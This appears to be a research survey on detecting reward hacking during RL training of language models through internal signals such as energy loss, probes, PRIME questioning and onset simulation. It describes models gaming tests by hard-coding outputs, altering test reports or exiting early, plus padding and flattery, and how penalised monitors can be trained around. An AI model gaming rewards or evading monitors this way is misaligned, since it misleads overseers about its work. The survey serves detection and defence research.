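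Many of the false alarms were close to real hacks. In one, the model decided to return the always-equal object but stopped before writing any code. Another answer contained code to alter the test report but was labelled honest. In a third, the code ended the process with a slightly different command, which might have fooled the tests. In three others, the model proposed returning the same answer to every input and called this a "hack". In most of the rest, it considered one of the exploits in its reasoning and then dropped it. The detector evidently responds to plans and talk about hacking as well as to hacking. A developer might welcome such warnings, but they make it harder to measure how often the policy hacks.

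A further experiment showed how narrow the detector is. It had learned from examples of three named exploits, and suppressing them did not stop the model from cheating in another way. The researchers adjusted the model's hidden states during generation whenever the detector's score was high. On 64 problems, this reduced the number of answers with a detected exploit from 24 to zero, and the model passed the tests on as many problems as before. But some answers with hard-coded outputs remained. At a stronger setting, one solution ignored its input and returned prepared answers in the order of the tests.

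The method for penalising a detector's score during RL also matters. When the researchers reduced the reward for flagged tokens and answers, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs. When they ran the old hacked answers through the trained models, the frozen detector still flagged nearly all of them. The detectors that stopped flagging answers at their original thresholds came from the other method, which sent gradients through the detector into the policy and so trained the policy to lower the score directly.

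EPPO also applies its energy-loss penalty through the reward, so it may preserve the energy-loss signal better than a direct gradient penalty would. But running old answers through a new model does not test whether the detector would catch a new exploit.

The elaborate design may not be essential. A linear probe trained on the same transcripts detected hacking less accurately but suppressed it equally well when used to adjust the reward.

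### Longer and more realistic tasks

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, looked for a hacking direction in activations from coding sessions of up to 120 turns. They gave Qwen3.5-27B tasks with corrupted tests that only a hack could pass. The model hacked in 42 of 103 sessions without further training. A language model labelled sentences in which Qwen3.5-27B chose to hack or declined to.

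Hacking sentences and declining sentences both tend to come just before the model acts. The direction that separates hacking sentences from all others therefore had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the corresponding direction for declining. A detector based on the hacking direction alone would partly respond to decisions in general. Meek and colleagues removed the shared part by scaling both directions to length 1 and subtracting the declining direction from the hacking direction.

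They then used the resulting direction at layer 35 of 64 to control the model. Whenever a hidden state moved past a fixed limit towards hacking, they pushed it back to that limit. With one such limit, the hacking rate fell from 27% to 3%, while the share of ordinary problems solved hardly changed, from 75% to 77%. Each rate comes from only 60 sessions. Adding rules against reward hacking to the prompt reduced hacking about as much, to 2%.

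Steering away from the direction also had an effect outside programming, reducing hacking from 42% to 28% on written tasks from School of Reward Hacks. The activations had a different range on these tasks, so the researchers had to choose new settings using 91 examples. An alarm threshold set on code would probably need similar adjustment. Steering towards the direction also made characters in short stories lie more often, so it seems to represent something broader than gaming a test.

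### What carries over to learned rewards

Most of this evidence comes from programming tasks where code computes the reward or checks the result. None of the five studies trained a policy against a learned reward model. This matters because hacking a test usually involves a recognisable step, such as a decision to overwrite the test function, which often appears in a reasoning model's chain of thought. In RLHF, the policy has no access to the reward model or the scores. It may pad its answers because training has made stock phrases more likely, with no internal representation of gaming a measure. Activation along a direction derived from sentences about gaming metrics could then stay unchanged while answer quality falls.

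A developer could instead build a direction for the unwanted behaviour itself. For padding, they could write pairs of answers with the same content, one concise and one repetitive, and do the same for flattery or needless refusals. They would have to train the detector on each flaw in advance. The detector would also respond to padding that the policy had learned from its SFT data, so the developer would need to track how much the detector's score rises from the start of RL.

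The choice of layer limits the comparison with energy loss. Wu and Tang, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, and Meek and colleagues all read layers between about 45% and 75% of the way through their models. These layers may be good places to find a general concept like cheating, whereas the final layers largely prepare the next word, so a detector that works in the middle of a model is no evidence for or against a norm measured at the end. The detector that reads the last four layers comes from the study of two adapters, and that study offers the weakest evidence about RL.

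The answers that Huang and colleagues sorted by hand would allow a more direct test with a learned reward. Each prompt has equal numbers of hacked and normal answers, so differences between prompts could not explain a detector's success. Researchers could train linear probes on 80 of the 100 prompts, one at a middle layer and one at the final layer, then compare both with energy loss on the other 20.

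## Whether internal signals mark reward hacking or any strong training

Energy loss rose in every PPO run that Miao and colleagues report. They treat a gradual increase as a normal part of RL and an excessive one as a sign of reward hacking. A sceptic would say that any strong training changes a model's activations, so a larger increase may only mean more training. The timing doesn't rule this out, because energy loss climbed throughout training, while plain PPO's win rates fell mainly in the later stages. Entropy is also an ambiguous warning sign, since it falls in healthy runs too.

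### A run with a sound reward

To tell the two readings apart, researchers need a control run with the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, but with a reward that the policy can raise only by improving its answers. If energy loss rises just as much in the control run, it measures the amount of training. If it rises much less, hacking is the most likely explanation for the extra increase in the hacked run.

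The runs should match in KL divergence as well as in steps. Suppose that over 400 steps energy loss rises from 2.0 to 3.0 in the hacked run and from 2.0 to 2.6 in the control. Hacking then seems to account for 0.4 of the increase. But if the hacked policy has moved 40 nats from the SFT model and the control only 25, the control's energy loss rose by 0.024 per nat. At that rate it would have risen by about 0.96 at 40 nats, so only about 0.04 of the hacked run's increase would be left to attribute to hacking.

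Matching on KL can also hide a real effect. If hacking itself drives the policy further from the SFT model, a comparison at equal KL removes part of that effect. Reporting comparisons at both equal steps and equal KL is safest. If energy loss shows a difference at equal steps but none at equal KL, it may still track hacking, but a developer could learn as much from the KL plot.

Nobody has a sound reward for helpfulness or tact, but researchers could use the gold reward model from the gold-model experiments as a substitute. They could train one policy on a proxy and another directly on the gold model, then compare energy loss in the two. The gold score is true quality by definition here, so the second policy cannot hack it. That policy could still learn to pad its answers if the gold model overrates long ones, so the researchers should check both runs for padding.

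### Which studies have a control

The energy-loss study has no such control run. Miao and colleagues plot energy loss for plain PPO and for EPPO, but EPPO cannot serve as the control because its penalty holds energy loss down. PPO with a KL penalty would have been more informative, since its win rates stayed stable to the end. A large rise in energy loss in that run would be evidence against the signal, but a small rise would be ambiguous because the KL penalty also keeps the policy closer to the SFT model.

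Miao and colleagues provide a partial control for MOP, the outlier count from InfoRM's latent space. When they used InfoRM instead of a standard reward model, the policy improved and MOP stayed low, so MOP does not rise in every RL run. But InfoRM supplied both the reward in those runs and the latent space used to measure MOP, and the policies trained with the two reward models may have moved different distances from the SFT model.

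Controls are easier to build in programming, where researchers can close the loophole. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, another version of their study of rewritten tests, report that the shortcut score stayed flat in a run with the loophole closed. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B with and without a loophole on three tasks, using ten random seeds for each setting. Two of the tasks resemble failures seen in RLHF. In one, the model answers medical questions and earns half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it writes biographies and can gain more reward by adding details than it loses for inventing them.

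Wong and colleagues used the clean runs as a baseline for performance and hacking rates. They did not ask whether an internal signal also rises without hacking. They published the three environments, so another researcher could measure energy loss in both clean runs and runs with hacking.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies how rewarding misbehaviour affects models trained to have a particular character. It includes a control, but measures behaviour in it rather than activations. The researchers trained two models for 50 steps of RL on bug-fixing tasks and restored the tests before grading, so that editing them earned no reward. They ran this control only once per model, so we can't tell how much its results vary between runs.

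Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, changed the reward partway through training. The proxy reward was an incomplete set of programming tests, and the gold reward was the complete set. At several points, they showed the policy the same hacked solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. They scored the policy by the share of solutions for which it clearly answered all three questions.

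After about 180 steps, the policy hacked in 40% of its answers and had a score of 0.74. When Beigi and colleagues switched it to the gold reward, hacking fell to 3% but the score stayed near 0.73, so a high score doesn't mean a model is currently hacking. When they switched it to random rewards, the score fell back towards 0.15 within 70 steps, so further training alone does not keep it high. However, every branch began with a policy that had already learned to hack, so the experiment cannot show whether sound training from the start would also have raised the score. The score is also based on the model's written answers, so energy loss, an internal signal, might behave differently.

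*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* tested its two adapters on identical prompts, but they are a weaker control because their training data differed.

### How a correct reward changes the last layer

One small experiment from 2026 measured how much the activations change when the reward is correct. The researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems, and a program checked each final answer against the true one, so the model had no flaw to exploit. Accuracy on sampled answers rose from 50% to 89%.

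Training changed the weights only slightly, by about 0.03% per weight matrix on average, and the change was almost the same in every layer. To compare activations, the researcher ran the same correct answers through the original and trained models. The relative difference between the models' hidden states was close to zero at the input and grew steadily to about 0.25 at the last layer.

A small change to the weights might produce a shift like this because disturbances build up from layer to layer. To test this, the researcher added random noise to the original weights, scaled to match the size of the RL update in each matrix. In the deep layers, the noise moved the activations roughly 100 times less than RL did. The RL shift was also concentrated in a few directions, with a single direction accounting for 40% to 50% of it in the early and middle layers. Training without reward hacking can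 therefore cause a large, orderly shift that someone might mistake for a sign of a particular behaviour.

This result weakens one argument for using energy loss to detect reward hacking. If ordinary RL also changes the last layer the most, the pronounced change Miao and colleagues found there is to be expected even without hacking.

The experiment is limited to a single run with one very small model on one artificial task, and it includes no matching measurement from a hacked run. The noise may also differ from the RL update in how widely it was spread across the parameters, not only in direction, and this could explain part of the 100-fold difference. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that RL modifies fewer parameters than supervised fine-tuning does, whereas the noise changed every weight matrix throughout.

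We can infer little about energy from a relative change of 0.25. A hidden state of length 100 that moves 25 units ends up with a length of about 103 if it moves at a right angle, but 75 if it moves straight towards zero. Energy loss could have risen, fallen or stayed the same in this run, and measuring it would have taken only a few more lines of code.

### What the labels can show

Comparing hacked and normal answers from the same policy avoids the problem of unequal training, but the result depends on the labels. For dialogue, GPT-4 labelled answers using a list of known habits, such as padding, so a padded answer counts as hacked even if the reward model gave it a low score. A simple test would be to label the SFT model's answers with the same list. If its padded answers also had high energy loss, before any RL, then energy loss would be tracking padding whether or not RL caused it.

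The human check has the same limitation. The two annotators used the same descriptions of hacking as GPT-4, so their 97.5% agreement with it shows that GPT-4 applied those descriptions as people would, but not that the descriptions covered every kind of hacking. Raw agreement can also be high when hacking is rare, even if GPT-4 misses many of the hacks. For example, if people found 10 hacked answers among the 200, and GPT-4 caught 5 of them and raised no false alarms, GPT-4 and the annotators would still agree on 195 answers, or 97.5%.

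Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.66 in this example. Beigi and colleagues report an average agreement of 94% and a kappa of 0.87 for their two judge models. Miao and colleagues report only percentage agreement and do not say how many of the 200 answers were hacked.

The labels for summaries are also a problem because they came from InfoRM, another internal signal from the same group. The main evidence that InfoRM's outliers are hacked answers comes from dialogue, where Miao and colleagues compared them with GPT-4's labels based on the same list of habits. The evidence for energy loss on summaries therefore depends indirectly on that list too. Researchers cannot easily avoid this by using a different reward model, because Miao and colleagues found only a weak link between outliers and hacking in reward models without InfoRM's compressed vector.

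The agreement between the two signals still suggests that both respond to something the same summaries have in common. InfoRM's signal is computed from a reward model and energy loss from the policy, and neither calculation uses the other, so they could easily have disagreed. Human annotators also largely agreed with InfoRM's labels. But if both signals responded to length, for example, they would agree about long summaries whether or not those summaries were bad.

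*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) analyses this problem for scores that estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. When the score and the labels share a bias, it shifts the AUROC in a consistent direction, so a larger sample doesn't correct the error. Length is the paper's main example, but the researchers expect any shared bias to have the same effect, possibly including biases related to vocabulary and writing style.

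A made-up example shows how much answer length can inflate a signal's AUROC. Half of a policy's answers are long, and the labeller marks 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones as hacked. A signal that is high for every long answer and low for every short one would have an AUROC of 0.80, although it measures only length. Among the long answers alone, its AUROC would be 0.5.

### Length, style, refusals and difficulty

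Although energy loss is averaged over tokens, answer length could still affect it if later tokens differ from earlier ones. Suppose energy loss is 2.0 for each of an answer's first 200 tokens and 3.0 for each token after that. A 200-token answer then averages 2.0 and a 400-token answer averages 2.5, whatever they contain. Comparing only the first 200 tokens of each answer would remove this difference.

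Refusals can create a gap in a similar way. If refusals have an energy loss of 3.0 and other answers 2.0, and refusals make up 60% of the hacked answers but 10% of the normal ones, the average is 2.6 for hacked answers and 2.1 for normal ones. Average energy loss would then differ between the groups even if needless and justified refusals had the same energy loss.

Wu and Tang checked whether style could explain their result, which the energy-loss study did not do. They built directions for verbosity, formality and code style, and these separated hacked answers from others with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.57, compared with 0.97 for the shortcut direction. Those three features are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The same test would be harder to pass on padded or flattering answers, because the style of those answers is often what earns the undeserved reward.

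Prompt difficulty is another possible cause, since a policy may hack more often on hard prompts. Jin and colleagues found sparser final hidden states on harder inputs. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that the total L2 norm of the activations depended mainly on task difficulty, with competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions both causing strong growth in the norm across layers. Sudden spikes in the norm depended more on whether the task was mathematical or relied on knowledge.

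It is unclear whether harder prompts would raise or lower energy loss, since a larger vector leaving the final layer would lower it. Comparing hacked and normal answers to the same prompt would rule out difficulty as the cause of a gap in energy loss. If the gap also remained between answers of similar length, with refusals analyzed separately, the case for energy loss as a sign of reward hacking would be much stronger.

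### False alarms and a drifting threshold

Even a detector with 90% recall produces mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. If it wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, and 5% of all answers are hacked, only 45 of its 140 flags per 1,000 answers are correct, or 32%. In general,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of hacked answers, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. With recall fixed at 90%, precision varies as follows:

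| Share of answers hacked | Precision with 10% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 25% | 75% | 97% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

A detector tested on equal numbers of hacked and honest answers will therefore look much better than it performs early in a run, when hacking is still rare. But even at 32% precision, a flagged answer is more than six times as likely to be hacked as a randomly chosen one.

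A developer can also estimate how common hacking is from the number of flags. In this example 14% of answers are flagged, and subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between recall and false-alarm rate gives the right answer:

$$\frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.05$$

This works only while both rates stay the same, and a signal that rises with ordinary training will change them. Suppose the signal follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and training raises it by half a standard deviation for every answer. The old threshold now flags about 22% of honest answers and 96% of hacked ones, and precision drops to 19%. The share of flagged answers rises from 14% to 25%, so the same calculation now puts the share of hacked answers at 19%, although it is still 5%. A matched control run would show how far the threshold needs to move.

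### Signals used as training penalties

Once a signal becomes a training penalty, as energy loss did in EPPO, a low value is no longer good evidence that hacking has stopped. The developer needs a check that does not depend on the signal, such as human judgements, a held-out quality score or fresh labels. Miao and colleagues checked EPPO with GPT-4's judgements and with InfoRM's latent space, where they found fewer outliers.

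Results from 2026 differ on how well a signal survives being used as a penalty. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once they penalised its output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained vision and language models with up to 32 billion parameters against various internal signals. In most settings, a linear probe could still detect the concept afterwards, though often only after they refitted it. Refitting requires newly labelled answers from the trained model, so a developer who penalises an internal signal should plan for another round of labelling.

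## Whether internal signals warn earlier or show more than the score gap

Even an imperfect internal signal would be worth monitoring if it changed before held-out quality fell, or if it improved on forecasts made from reward scores alone. To test this, researchers would need to record the internal signal and the reward scores during the same RLHF run and compare them, which no published study appears to have done as of December 2026. The best evidence on early warning comes from programming tasks with programmatic rewards.

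### The missing comparison

Two studies by Miao and colleagues tracked internal signals alongside win rates for the same models, energy loss in the earlier study and MOP in the later one, but neither reported a lead time. The MOP paper notes that MOP rises sharply when outliers appear in the latent space, but MOP is a count of those outliers, so the two almost have to coincide.

A direct test would forecast held-out quality $k$ steps ahead, once with the internal signal and once without it. For energy loss, the forecast could be

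$$\hat q_{t+k}=a+b\,q_t+c\,g_t+d\,t+e\,E_t$$

where $q_t$ is held-out quality at step $t$, $g_t$ is the score gap and $E_t$ is energy loss. Researchers would fit the coefficients on some runs and measure the forecast errors on others. If leaving out the last term made the forecasts no worse, energy loss would add nothing to the scores. The formula includes the step number so that a signal doesn't look useful merely because it climbs steadily. The test also needs separate runs, since neighbouring checkpoints in one run are nearly identical.

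### Questioning the model about hacked solutions

Beigi and colleagues studied early warning in the most detail. Their measure, PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation), is based mainly on a model's answers to questions, not on its activations.

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems from CodeContests, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward and the complete set as the gold reward. The incomplete tests had much the same three loopholes as in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete tests but less than 10% of the complete ones.

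At each checkpoint, the policy answered the three questions about the same hacked solutions, and two judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions whose three replies all earned at least 4.

The scores for judging correctness, predicting the test result and explaining the exploit passed 0.25 in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained 25% of the policy's answers near step 164.

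Beigi and colleagues call 0.35 a descriptive threshold and report the same order for nearby values. By step 124 the PRIME score had covered about a third of its rise from 0.15 to 0.77, and by step 164 the hack rate had covered a slightly larger share of its rise to 0.65, so the lead doesn't seem to depend on comparing an early point on one curve with a late point on the other.

The table groups 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and gives each group's average hack rate 20 steps later. This comparison checks whether the score predicts more than the current hack rate does.

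| PRIME score now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now in between | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints with little hacking but a high PRIME score went on to hack more than checkpoints with a lot of hacking but a low score. The score also roughly predicted how soon sustained hacking would begin: within about 20 steps at a score of 0.55, within about 40 at 0.35, and after more than 60 at 0.15.

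Beigi and colleagues don't report the error of these forecasts on new runs. Each cell of the table has an average of only about 22 of the 200 checkpoints, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. A forecast may also fail to apply to another model. Llama 3 8B Instruct finished with a higher PRIME score than the main model (0.82 against 0.78), but hacked in only 48% of its answers, compared with 65% for the main model.

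### A lead over the hack rate

The 40-step lead is measured against the hack rate, not the score gap. In the same experiment, the share of complete tests passed peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share of incomplete tests passed climbed to 86%. True quality had therefore started to fall about 24 steps before the PRIME score reached its threshold. A developer tracking the complete tests might have noticed the problem first, although a peak becomes clear only after the pass rate has fallen somewhat.

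The gold score turned so early partly because of solutions that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. These solutions became more common before outright hacking did, and they widen the score gap without counting towards the hack rate. The table therefore compares PRIME with a weaker signal than the score gap, and adding the average gap to the forecast could remove some or all of PRIME's advantage.

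The PRIME score gave a warning that the score gap would have missed, which was that the policy could quickly resume hacking. As noted earlier, the PRIME score stayed high when a switch to the gold reward nearly stopped the hacking, so it was a false alarm about the policy's current behaviour. But when the researchers restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run. Still, a developer who knew that the policy had hacked before would have had reason to expect this.

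Beigi and colleagues also calculated a difference-of-means direction for each of the three abilities, using hidden states at the end of the question, before the model replied. On held-out examples, these directions identified highly rated replies with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. During training, the activation signals appeared 4 to 7 steps before the corresponding change in the replies.

A developer could not have used these directions to catch hacking in that run, because the researchers calculated them at step 200, well after hacking had become established. Directions from an earlier run might work, but the researchers didn't test this. The method also requires giving the model the same questions, so it saves only the work of generating and rating the replies. The directions do seem to matter for hacking. Removing all three from the hidden states cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while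 coding accuracy outside the test environment fell only from 61% to 59%.

### Predicting the onset before training

A forecast made before the run starts would warn even earlier. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts the onset of hacking by simulating a run from the records of smaller runs. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

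For each programming problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the model will produce a correct answer, a hack or something else. It uses neither activations nor a score gap. At each simulated step, it draws some answers and then adjusts the probabilities using effects learned from real runs. These include effects between problems, since a reward for a hack on one can make hacks on others more likely.

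Deng and colleagues found that models that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner. The same starting model could also reach onset at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem. The initial hack rate is therefore a poor forecast by itself. The current hack rate, which Beigi and colleagues used for comparison, should be more informative close to onset.

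Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimating each median from five real runs of the same recipe and testing it on five others gave an average error of 23.5%. Across the recipes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85.

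The average error of 11.3% makes the forecast look slightly better than it is. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never became dominant and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error would be 12.9%. The large error from five real runs also shows that onset varies a lot by chance, so a forecast that is accurate for the median can still be far off for any one run.

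The 10 small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. The simulation takes almost no compute, so the method saves compute mainly when a developer wants to compare many recipes. It also needs the starting model's hack rate on each problem. To measure this, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about 20 times as many answers as an average run of the larger model generates, though a smaller sample might be enough.

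Deng and colleagues used the simulator's forecasts to help choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. However, the simulator can only predict hacks that someone already knows how to detect and count. Predicting padding or flattery would first require a rule that separates hacked answers from honest ones, and Deng and colleagues did not test the method with a learned reward.

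### Hacks that are visible in the answer

An internal signal may also add nothing because the hack is easy to see in the text. The researcher who trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a correct reward later planted a bug in the answer checker, so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus.

At first the model never produced this wrong answer, so RL had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then printed it in the prompt as a previous attempt, added an example that copied it, and made the problems longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the printed number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

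A linear probe on the activations separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that checked whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because adding every term usually produces a larger number. The probe detected a real signal, since its AUROC fell to 0.54 when the researcher shuffled the labels, but it offered no advantage over checking the answer.

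Before the model began to write, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, close to guessing. All answers to a prompt share the same hidden state at that point, so the probe could only have learned which prompts tend to lead to copying. A tendency to copy that was equally strong for every prompt would not have raised the AUROC, so the result doesn't rule out a signal that, like PRIME, changes from one checkpoint to the next.

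The researcher then tried to produce a hack that would be harder to see, using a checker that required at least four lines of working but did not verify them. The model could have written plausible steps and finished with the printed number, but it learned to do the arithmetic instead, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The researcher concluded that the next step is to study learned rewards, where there may be no easy way to check the answer. These were single runs of a very small model, and a more capable one might learn disguised hacks that this one did not.

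The energy-loss study uses learned rewards, but it can't show whether activations reveal hidden hacking. GPT-4 identified the hacked dialogue answers by reading them, so every hack in the comparison was visible in the text. At best, measuring energy loss could have identified the same answers sooner or with fewer resources. To show that it adds information, researchers would need hacks that a judge misses at first but people can later confirm, such as invented facts that take time to check.

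Reading many answers together can also reveal changes that are hard to notice in one answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues, who added known biases to a judge model's scores, tested this with an AI agent that searched the records of a training run. The agent had the prompts, answers, scoring criteria and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or any activations. It compared early answers with late ones, looked for a pattern that had become more common, then narrowed down when it began.

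Across six runs, the best version of the agent estimated when hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from one run in which hacking developed slowly and its onset was uncertain. A simpler monitor that examined each training step separately missed the hacking in three runs, and giving it the proxy scores did not help. The agent's method is better suited to explaining a failed run than to preventing one, because it works backward from late answers to early ones. All six runs ended in hacking, so this comparison cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

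Repeating these runs while also recording energy loss would be a good way to make the missing comparison. The researchers recorded a proxy reward and a clean reward at every step, and the rewards came from a judge model, which is closer to RLHF than unit tests are. The onset dates would be an unfair reference point because Wang, Hao and colleagues defined onset partly by the size of the score gap. A fall in the clean reward, or in scores from a separate judge, would be fairer.

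### Warnings before an answer is complete

Activations have a clearer advantage within a single answer, because a detector can read each token as the model writes it, while a judge usually needs the finished answer. Meek and colleagues examined this in coding sessions, using the last 128 tokens of reasoning before the model edited a file or took another action. They measured how far the hidden states pointed along a hacking direction in windows of 20 tokens. The highest value in a window predicted a hacking edit better than the average did.

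This kind of warning could stop an agent before it changes a file. It is less valuable in RLHF training, where a bad answer usually does no harm until the algorithm reinforces it, so the developer can wait for the whole answer. The result still suggests recording the highest energy loss in an answer as well as the average. Nobody appears to have tested this for padding or flattery.

### The cost of each signal

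Cost is the strongest argument for internal signals. Suppose that the policy's answers beat the SFT model's in 60% of human comparisons at one checkpoint, and that the true win rate later falls to 55%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of comparisons needed at each checkpoint is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60\times0.40+0.55\times0.45)}{(0.60-0.55)^2}\approx1{,}530$$

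At three minutes per comparison, this would take about 77 hours per checkpoint. Detecting a 10-point fall would take only about a quarter as many comparisons, but by then training would have done more damage. Frequent checks would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, from 5% with one test to 64% with 20 independent tests, unless the developer used a stricter threshold.

Comparing the two checkpoints' answers directly is more efficient. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fall from 60% to 55% means that the later checkpoint would beat the earlier one about 45% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 750 comparisons in total, instead of 1,530 at each checkpoint. However, a direct comparison doesn't show whether either checkpoint is still better than the SFT model.

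A judge model removes most of the human work but has its own biases. Judging 1,530 pairs in both orders takes 3,060 judgements. Many developers can afford this at every checkpoint, so it is often fairest to compare an internal signal with a judge model rather than a panel of people.

Calculating energy loss takes far less computation than either. For a model with 8 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 entries, processing one token takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations, while adding up the absolute values of two hidden states takes about 16,000, a millionth as many. A developer can therefore calculate energy loss for every answer in every batch.

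Setting a reliable alarm takes much more work than measuring the internal signal. To estimate a recall of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, a developer needs about 385 hacked answers. If only 5% of answers are hacked, people would have to read about 7,700 to find that many. The developer may have to repeat some of this work for a new model, or when ordinary training shifts the signal. An uncalibrated signal could still help choose which checkpoints people should evaluate, but it would save little work if it rose later than a judge model's scores fell.

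The table compares the main signals. The entries for energy loss and MOP assume that the results of Miao and colleagues hold for other models.

| Signal | Access needed | Labels needed | How often one can read it | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap with human judges | Answers and proxy scores | About 1,530 comparisons per checkpoint for a five-point fall | At a few checkpoints | Any loss of quality that people notice | Small falls, errors that raters overlook, failures on untested prompts |
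| Score gap with a judge or second reward model | Answers and proxy scores | Occasional human checks, plus preference data for a new reward model | At every checkpoint | Flaws found only in the proxy | Mistakes that both evaluators share, failures on untested prompts |
| KL, entropy and length | Token probabilities and answers | None | In every batch | Sudden changes, padding | Small exploits, such as a flattering phrase |
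| Energy loss | The policy's hidden states | Hacked and normal answers, to set a threshold | In every batch | Padding, digressions, needless refusals | Possibly flattery and invented facts |
| MOP | InfoRM's latent vectors | Preference data to train InfoRM | At every checkpoint, or every batch if InfoRM supplies the reward | Answers unlike the SFT model's | Hacks that barely change the latent vector |
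| Trained detectors | The policy's hidden states | Examples with and without hacking | At every token | Hacking similar to the examples | New kinds of hacking |
| PRIME questions | The policy's replies at each checkpoint | Known hacked solutions, ratings from judge models | At every checkpoint | Ability to recognise and explain an exploit, even when hacking is rare | Exploits missing from the examples, habits the policy can't explain |
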